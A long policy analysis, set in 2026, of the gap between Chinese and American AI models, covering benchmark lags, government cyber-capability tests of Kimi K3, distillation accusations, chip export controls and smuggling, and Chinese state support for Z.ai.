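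Both of these lags are backward-looking. scaling01 also estimated how long China would take to match the best existing American model. Extending the Chinese trend on ECI put China at the estimated level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched the model. This forecast is much less certain because it assumes that the trend continues, but it explains how K3 could be five months behind by one count while China's projected lag behind the most capable American model was nearly a year.

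UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 within a week of its announcement, before Moonshot released the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to some of their tests. Their findings appeared on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser to measure how far a model gets towards a working attack, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome on this test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 achieved it on none.

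The American average was also far above the best score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment two weeks earlier, which was Mythos Preview's 57%. GLM-5.2's score rose only from 21% to 24% between the two tests, so most of the difference probably comes from rapid improvement in American models rather than changes in the set-up.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if instructed to and given initial access. They added that The Last Ones has no defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

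K3's overall hacking score has a wider margin of error than other models' scores because the testers derived it from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers cannot use all of that ability, whereas anyone who downloads K3 can use all of K3's.

### The gap widens in the autumn

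By 16 September K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 60, level with K3 and seven points above GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61, so the best Chinese models were then three points behind the leader.

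By late November the gap was 18 points, with Fable 5.2 on 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 47. Much of the apparent widening may come from a change in method. Artificial Analysis had just added new benchmarks, and the Chinese models lost ground on some of them, including one that measures how often a model invents answers. K3 had scored 60 under the previous method, and its successor is unlikely to be 13 points worse. The growth of the gap from three points to 18 is therefore a poor measure of how much ability changed, although American developers did release much stronger models in those months.

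ECI offers a better comparison over time. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware, while scaling01 had put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July. Part of the increase may reflect timing, since scaling01 measured K3 at its launch. On this index, the gap was unusually small in the summer and by autumn had returned to about the seven-month average that Epoch AI found for the period since 2023.

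Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag will grow to as much as nine months if American companies manage to block distillation, but it does not explain how it arrived at that number. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that the gap on LiveBench had narrowed to 3%, but only three of the top 15 models there were Chinese, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

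The newest evidence concerns delays to Chinese models. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November, but it may now come out in the first quarter of 2027 or later. What came out on 23 November was GLM-5.4, which Z.ai developed from an existing 750-billion-parameter model. Thanks to a new design, the company says, it can match models three or four times as large. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, but K4 may not arrive until the middle of 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes these details to unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. They blamed the delays on new American limits on rented computing power and tighter safeguards against distillation.

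### Distillation and the accusations

To distil a model, a developer writes a large set of questions or tasks, collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the other the student. The teacher's written reasoning is especially useful, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. A developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers.

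Chinese companies and universities openly distill American models. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that Beijing was encouraging it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Most of this work produces small models that perform selected tasks at low cost. It is not illegal, and developers in other countries do it too. American companies and officials object more specifically that China's leading developers broke the companies' terms of use and hid their identities to copy the most advanced abilities into their own flagship models.

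Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, according to TechInformed, so DeepSeek's share must have been very small. Anthropic traced part of the Moonshot traffic by matching details in the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

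The accusations then grew. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with its models through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. After K3's release, Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Fable. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Better detection may account for some of that growth.

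On 8 September three US agencies backed the American companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) noted that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed it. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also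 alleged that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

Beijing rejected the claims as unfounded, described distillation as common practice and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting where copying amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the agencies' allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered questions from The Next Web or other outlets at the time. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

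Most of the evidence comes from interested parties. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and the US government is trying to hold back Chinese AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times in September that the allegations were still contested. The strongest support from other sources is Reuters' November reporting, because it cites people who know the Chinese companies' operations. They said the new safeguards against distillation had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. One said Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because it had become harder to collect data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If this is true, Moonshot was relying on distillation to some extent, though that would not establish the source of K3's gains.

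To prevent copying, American companies check customers' identities more strictly, look for accounts that run day and night, and hide their models' full reasoning. The three agencies also advised companies to secretly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. The Next Web objected that some of these suspects would be ordinary customers, who would get worse answers and never find out. In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plans would worry Chinese developers. The slowdown that Reuters reported at Z.ai and Moonshot suggests that the companies' own measures have had more effect than he expected.

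### What copying would mean for the gap

If the accusations are right, distillation explains how Chinese developers with far less computing power stay within months of the frontier. It also explains why they do not pass it, since a developer that depends on copying has to wait for each American release, collect the new model's answers, then train, test and release its own model. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, so the collecting can start quickly, but the remaining steps set a minimum lag. That minimum is longer when an American company withholds its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because outsiders cannot collect its answers.

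Timing and quantity also limit some of the accusations. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so Fable's answers could have improved K3 in post-training but came too late to shape most of its pretraining. If each of Anthropic's 200 million suspect exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 200 billion, or 0.6% of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V4 Pro. Chinese models therefore cannot have gotten most of their general knowledge by copying Claude. Copying could matter more in post-training, which uses much less data and now produces much of the improvement in ability. According to Qian, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training will take up 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, compared with about 5% in early 2024.

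The Decoder suggested that distillation also accounts for K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so copied Claude answers would include few examples of such work, and a model trained on them would be good at general tasks but poor at hacking. This is plausible, but K3 also did badly on FrontierMath, and V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did badly on PortBench, although nobody filters requests to do mathematics or rewrite programs. Chinese models may be weaker on hard, unfamiliar problems of every kind, which could result from copying, a shortage of computing power or tuning towards well-known benchmarks.

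Other evidence indicates that Chinese developers do much more than copy. K3 beat every American model, including Fable 5, on Arena's test of building web pages, which a developer that only imitated those models would struggle to do. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero needed no teacher model. scaling01 noticed that Chinese models improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index from about autumn 2025, and listed distillation as one possible reason, along with luck and the relative ease of repeating what others have done.

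Nobody knows how much wider the gap would be without copying. In the autumn of 2026, American companies tightened their defences and Z.ai's next flagship fell behind schedule, but that delay doesn't isolate the effect of copying. The safeguards were only part of the reason for it, according to Reuters' sources, and Washington's limits on rented chips, which took effect in November, could lengthen it. Moonshot's reported move to Google's and Meta's models suggests that two companies cannot stop distillation by themselves, because a copier can turn to any other developer whose model is better than its own.

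## Huawei's chips and rented Nvidia hardware: China's shortage of compute

Chinese developers rent American chips abroad because they cannot get enough good ones at home. They have to divide a limited supply among training, experiments and serving customers. McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the compute used in a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year on average since 2018. McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and wants the United States to keep its export controls. DeepSeek, which has reason to want the controls lifted, has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint.

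According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share at about an eighth of the world's total, counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The size of individual sites also matters, because the chips in a large pretraining run must exchange data constantly. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

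### From chipmaking tools to accelerators

The supply chain for an accelerator starts with the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Export restrictions prevent ASML from selling them to China, Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

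Chipmakers called foundries use these machines to manufacture other companies' designs. Nvidia's foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. US rules bar Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made there, so Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC has been unable to move beyond a 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020. Newer processes fit more circuits into the same area and reduce the power needed per calculation.

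The next obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China makes too little of it, and the United States restricted exports in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million Ascend dies (bare pieces of processor silicon) in 2025 but had enough memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* also identifies a bottleneck in advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit.

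Even Huawei's existing output may exceed what China can make on its own. TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and McGuire suspects that most or all of Huawei's recent 910B and 910C chips contain these dies.

### How much Huawei can make

DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei's newer 950 series does not close the gap. US export rules rate chips by total processing performance, which multiplies the number of calculations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each. The Ascend 950DT, which Huawei planned to mass-produce from late 2026, can do 2,000 trillion calculations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of 8,000, compared with about 16,000 for the H100.

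According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's newest accelerator, the Rubin R200, performs 35,000 trillion calculations a second on dense workloads, 17.5 times as many as Huawei's 950DT, and has twice the memory and about five times the memory bandwidth. This agrees with McGuire's forecast that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027, up from about five times in late 2025.

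Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips with larger numbers of them, so total output matters more than how single chips compare. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites McGuire's estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls. McGuire also supports the controls, but the figures Anthropic chose come from the forecast more favourable to Huawei.

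In that forecast, Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, double what McGuire considers likely. Nvidia makes 6.75 million and then about 10.1 million, so Huawei's output rises from 30% of Nvidia's to 40%. Huawei's share of compute still falls from 4% to 2%, which implies that the average Nvidia chip goes from about seven times as powerful as the average Huawei chip to about 20 times.

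| Estimate | Huawei compared with | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case (cited by Anthropic) | Nvidia | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, median case | Nvidia | Under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia | Under 4% | About 1% in 2028 without foreign memory |
| Institute for Progress | All US production | 0.9 to 2.3% | – |

The best independent check is the estimate from Epoch AI, which does not campaign for the controls. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, measures output in units of Nvidia's B300 chip. According to the Hudson Institute, its figures are 62,000 to 160,000 units for Huawei and 6.89 million for the United States. All four estimates depend on assumptions about Huawei's unpublished production, but even a threefold error would leave Huawei far behind.

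### What Nvidia may sell to China

As of December 2026, the US government allows Nvidia to sell two AI chips to China, the H20 and the H200, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026). The H200 is roughly an H100 with faster memory, and it is two generations behind Rubin. Nvidia also asked to sell Blackwell, the generation in between, but the government never agreed.

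President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule in January. BIS reviews each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. Sales to China may not reduce American supply or exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and H200s that pass through the United States on the way to China face a 25% tariff.

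Beijing then limited the imports itself to steer companies towards Chinese chips. In August 2026 it admitted the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. If McGuire's median forecast is right, Huawei's entire 2026 output is equivalent to roughly 550,000 H100s, so admitting the chips in Hong Kong would have doubled the new supply.

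Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of the H200 and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that these shipments had stopped but did not explain why. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales as chief executive, had resigned five days earlier over his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under American investigation. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. At the start of December he told Congress that a total ban would push China to build up its own industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

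### Rented chips and the November rule

For years American controls covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so a Chinese company could rent an Nvidia chip in Malaysia that it could not legally import. The Institute for Progress estimates that such rentals supply 24% of China's AI compute, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Mint.

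BIS moved to close this gap on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre that they know will provide large amounts of compute to a company based in China or another restricted country. The threshold is a total rating of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, well below the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work, because BIS adds together data centres that share a workload, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

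The rule also covers chips already in place, and data centres with large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will decide each application case by case. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, although American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

Two gaps remain. BIS exempts systems that recommend products or videos, and Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems alongside their AI development. A Chinese company may also still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

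The rule hurts some developers more than others. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on Nvidia chips abroad (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for compute in Europe, according to The Business Times. The rule applies worldwide, so large contracts in Europe would also need licences. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the time between major releases from six months to a year or more.

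The rule can explain only part of the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which was already late a few days after the rule took effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects safeguards against distillation to slow Chinese developers first. He expects the limits on rented chips to matter more later, for the long pretraining runs needed to build a new flagship model.

### Smuggling

Chinese companies also use smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and Epoch AI inferred the rest because much smuggling goes undetected. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips provide 22% of China's AI compute in 2026,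 and by its figures rented and smuggled chips together provide almost half.

The largest suspected case is Megaspeed, which sent about $12 billion worth of Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026). American prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to one indictment, possibly in the same case, an American official went to inspect a company's servers in a South-East Asian warehouse in December 2025 and was shown dummy machines. They bore stickers peeled from the real servers, which the company had sent to China.

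Trade statistics also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found a far larger mismatch with Taiwan, where China's figure is 75 times Taiwan's. Part of that gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it ships one. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Nanos and colleagues have better evidence in the average price of servers from Indonesia and Malaysia, which is $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too high for ordinary servers.

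Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, long said there was no evidence that chips were being diverted to China. On 1 December he acknowledged under oath that some had been, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, whose account of the closed hearing is reported in UNN's *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledged the diversion of AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia now requires foreign cloud companies that rent out its chips to use software that verifies each chip's location. The US government is increasing its export-control officers abroad from eight in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026. Until now, a single officer has covered all of South-East Asia.

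### DeepSeek's move to Ascend

Switching from Nvidia to Huawei means changing software as well as chips. Developers program Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, a set of tools and libraries that AI researchers have built on for more than a decade. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is open source. Code tuned for CUDA does not run on Huawei's Ascend chips without changes, and engineers must rewrite or replace the parts that make it fast.

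In August 2025, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, which government officials had encouraged it to use. This was the company's first known attempt at training on Ascend. Training demands more of the hardware than serving customers does, because thousands of chips must work in step for weeks and one failure can halt them all, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer's question.

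Since then DeepSeek has been moving its libraries from CUDA to CANN. Huawei supported DeepSeek V4 from the day of its release, and the Ascend 950PR handles the 4-bit number format that V4 uses, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. This helps DeepSeek run V4 on Chinese chips, but it is not evidence that V4 was trained on them. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained what was then its latest model on banned American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for their newest models, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

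Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, which shows that large training runs on them are possible. Triolo calls 2027 the critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance.

### What the $6 million for DeepSeek V3 covered

The $6 million often quoted as the cost of DeepSeek V3, the usual evidence that Chinese developers can manage with few chips, covers only the estimated rent for the final training run. It leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research, salaries, data collection and the later training that turned V3 into R1. A developer also needs chips all year, and renting V3's 2,048 chips for a year at the $2 per chip per hour that DeepSeek assumed would cost about $36 million.

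DeepSeek's need for compute has also grown. V4 Pro trained on 2.2 times as many tokens as V3 and has 1.3 times as many active parameters. If compute rises in proportion to both, V4 Pro's pretraining took about three times as much as V3's. V4 Pro came out 16 months after V3, and at McGuire's average growth rate the compute in a leading training run rises almost sevenfold in that time. DeepSeek's methods reduce the cost of each model, but on this rough estimate the company is still falling further behind in scale.

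### Electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and some observers expect this to offset its weaker chips. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than ten times what the United States added. Chhabra called China's advantage in power "commanding" and said its grid keeps 80 to 100% more capacity than it needs, compared with a typical 15% for American regional grids.

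Cheap, plentiful power helps Huawei's strategy, because many weak chips use more electricity than a few strong ones doing the same work. But China has few chips, and more electricity cannot relieve its shortage of memory or advanced foundries. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts. For comparison, 1.5 gigawatts is less than half a percent of the generating capacity China added in 2024, though much of that capacity is solar and wind, which do not produce power all the time.

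Electricity supply could still narrow the gap, because American companies' chip advantage will grow more slowly if they cannot connect new data centres to power quickly enough.

### Do the controls hold China back?

Supporters of the controls point to Huawei's small output and the delays at Moonshot and Z.ai. Opponents argue that the controls created the Chinese industry now competing with Nvidia. For example, an essay in American Affairs argues that Chinese foundries had been reluctant to buy inferior Chinese tools, and that the October 2022 controls added "rocket fuel" to toolmakers' attempts to win them over. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

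Export controls and tighter financing also pushed Chinese developers toward cheaper computation, according to a Brookings commentary cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Anthropic argues that efficiency multiplies compute but cannot replace it, because a company with more chips gains more from the same improvement and can run more experiments to find the next one. This argument serves Anthropic's interests, but DeepSeek's publication of its methods supports it, because American developers can apply those methods on far larger clusters.

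Huang's claim that sales would keep China dependent on American technology has a weaker basis. Beijing had been financing its own chip industry for years before the controls, and when Washington approved the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out. McGuire thinks Beijing refused an earlier Nvidia chip mainly to bargain for approval of better ones. Whatever the motive, the Chinese government has shown that it will restrict purchases when it sees an advantage, which limits how dependent sales could make China.

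The evidence suggests that over the next two years the controls will hold China back more than they help it. Huawei's revenue is growing quickly, but its share of compute is shrinking, and one of the estimates showing this comes from an institute with no stake in the policy. In the longer run, the controls' effect depends on whether Chinese companies learn to make high-bandwidth memory and better chipmaking tools. The controls give them a reason to do so and a market for the results. Chan expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term and China's industry to become harder to cut off over time.

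America's lead in compute has so far produced a much smaller lead in models. Chinese developers have about a seventh as much compute as American ones by Epoch AI's figures, or a sixteenth by 80,000 Hours' figures, yet their models trail by only six or seven months. Rented and smuggled chips are already in Epoch AI's total or would raise it only modestly, so copying, published research and efficient engineering must explain much of why the models are so close. The November rule will show how well these methods work with fewer chips. Since operators have until February to get licences and flagship models take months to train, the rule's full effect is unlikely to show before the middle of 2027.

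## Z.ai and public money: how the Chinese state supports AI companies

Chinese AI developers have to buy scarce chips with far less private money than American developers can raise, and the state makes up some of the difference. Z.ai has received nearly every kind of state support available. It grew out of a state university, several city governments bought shares in it, and public bodies are among its most important customers.

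### From Tsinghua University to the stock exchange

Z.ai began in June 2019 as Zhipu, a company incubated by Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Caixin (2025). Its founder, Tang Jie, is a Tsinghua computer scientist. City governments then invested through their own investment companies and through state guidance funds, which use government money to draw private capital into chosen industries. The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek’s success* (2025) lists Beijing's Zhongguancun Science City, the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund and funds from Chengdu, Hangzhou and Zhuhai among its investors. Two Hangzhou city companies joined a 1 billion yuan funding round in March 2025, according to Digitimes, and state funds in Shanghai invested another 1 billion yuan ($140 million) that July. By then five cities were backing the company, probably in part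 because a shareholder can more easily ask for a local office, which brings jobs and taxes.

Public investors do not control Z.ai. Tang, the chairman Liu Debing and their associates vote together and held just under 30% of the shares in July 2026. Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Xiaomi and several private venture capital firms are also shareholders. Cash grants seem to have mattered little. Companies usually record government grants under "other income", and Z.ai's total other income in 2024 was 19.3 million yuan, less than 1% of its research and development spending that year.

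On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which means nobody may send them technology covered by US export controls without a licence. The department accused them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Z.ai called the decision baseless and told investors that it had not been relying on controlled American products and expected no serious harm.

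A year later, on 8 January 2026, Z.ai's shares began trading in Hong Kong. The price of HK$116.20 a share valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presented the listing as the city's own achievement, which put Beijing at the forefront of the global race to build large models.

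### Z.ai's sales, losses and market value

Z.ai is still a small business. Its revenue in 2025 was 724.3 million yuan (about $105 million), more than double the year before, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas. It lost 4.72 billion yuan. About a third of that came from non-cash items such as share-based pay and changes in the book value of investors' rights. Without them, Z.ai would still have lost 3.18 billion yuan, or 4.4 yuan for every yuan of sales.

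Investors nevertheless valued the company at $83 billion in early June 2026, according to Newswav's *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*. On 8 July the shares closed at HK$1,825, nearly 16 times the listing price. At that price, all 445.8 million shares would be worth HK$814 billion, or about $104 billion, close to 1,000 times the previous year's revenue. This overstates the company's value, because half of the shares are unlisted and the price comes from trading in the other half. The value also changes by tens of billions of dollars within weeks.

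Z.ai's high share price has made state investors less important to it. In eight rounds before the listing, it raised just over 8.3 billion yuan from state and private investors, about half the total that Digitimes counted. Knowledge Atlas' *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) set out a single sale of new shares in July for up to HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), about three times what the eight rounds raised. The company needed the money because it had used more than 93% of its listing proceeds within six months. It also plans to raise up to 15 billion yuan on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, according to Lee's *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*.

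### The state and the army as customers

Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, which many public bodies want because it keeps their data in-house. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* found that in the first nine months of that year, 13.6% of this income came from telecommunications, an industry that state-owned companies dominate in China, and 29.4% came from other public-sector clients. If those shares held for the whole year, the two groups provided about 32% of Z.ai's total revenue. The total from public bodies could be higher, since they may also buy its cloud services. According to ChinaTalk, Z.ai's second-biggest customer of 2025 was almost certainly a regional branch of China Telecom.

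Other Chinese AI companies also have ties to the state. iFlytek, the largest Chinese seller of language models in 2024 with 9.4% of the market, is partly state-owned. Orders from state customers give developers steady income and may be worth more to them than a grant, but fitting a model to each customer's machines takes staff. Z.ai's gross margin on this work fell from 66% to 49% in 2025, which the company attributed to the extra resources needed for delivery.

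The Chinese army buys AI too, and the best public evidence comes from its tenders. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied purchasing records from April to November 2020. It found 343 contracts for AI equipment and estimated that the army was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. Of the 273 suppliers it identified, only 8% were subject to American export controls or sanctions. A second CSET study, in 2025, covered 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were still the biggest winners, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won more than one contract were companies reporting no state ownership.

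These studies probably undercount the army's purchases, because it does not publish the most secret ones. It is also hard to tell from a notice how well a system works or whether soldiers use it. Still, the army clearly buys from ordinary technology companies, so Washington's list of known military suppliers will always be incomplete.

### National funds: money announced and money spent

Reports of Chinese state support often add up the announced sizes of very large funds, but these are mostly totals that officials hope to reach, often over many years. A guidance fund typically starts with government money and invests it in smaller funds, whose managers must raise the rest from banks, state companies and private investors.

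| Programme | Announced | Known payments |
|---|---|---|
| Third phase of the chip fund ("Big Fund III") | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), May 2024 | Shareholders have up to ten years to pay in |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), January 2025 | About $150 million to DeepSeek in June 2026 |
| National venture capital guidance fund | About 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion), March 2025 | Three regional funds of over 50 billion yuan each at launch in December 2025 |
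| Shanghai's computing vouchers | 600 million yuan ($84 million), July 2025 | No published total |

The chip fund exists mainly to build up semiconductor companies. It is also one of the AI fund's two founding partners, so adding the first two rows together counts some of the money twice. The $150 million that went to DeepSeek is less than 2% of the AI fund's announced size. The fund has other investments, but its size alone is a poor measure of how much developers have received.

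The venture capital fund is the largest of the four and the least specific to AI. Zheng Shanjie, head of China's economic planning agency, announced it at a press conference in March 2025, as Nover reported in *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. It covers advanced technology in general and will run for 20 years. Spread evenly, its trillion yuan comes to 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) a year across all the fields it covers, and officials expect most of that to come from local governments and private investors.

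### Plans, vouchers and cheap power

Other programmes create demand. In August 2025 the State Council set adoption targets under AI Plus, a policy to spread AI through the economy. It wants AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The guideline sets no budget for these targets and no method for measuring them. In practice, it signals to ministries, provinces and state companies that their superiors expect them to buy AI, and Z.ai's accounts show how much such purchases can be worth.

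The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues the same policy. The Communist Party's recommendations for the plan, from October 2025, called for implementing AI Plus "in full" and using AI in industry, scientific research, public services and government. A five-year plan sets priorities and leaves the spending to later budgets, so this one, too, is better evidence of what the state intends than of what it spends.

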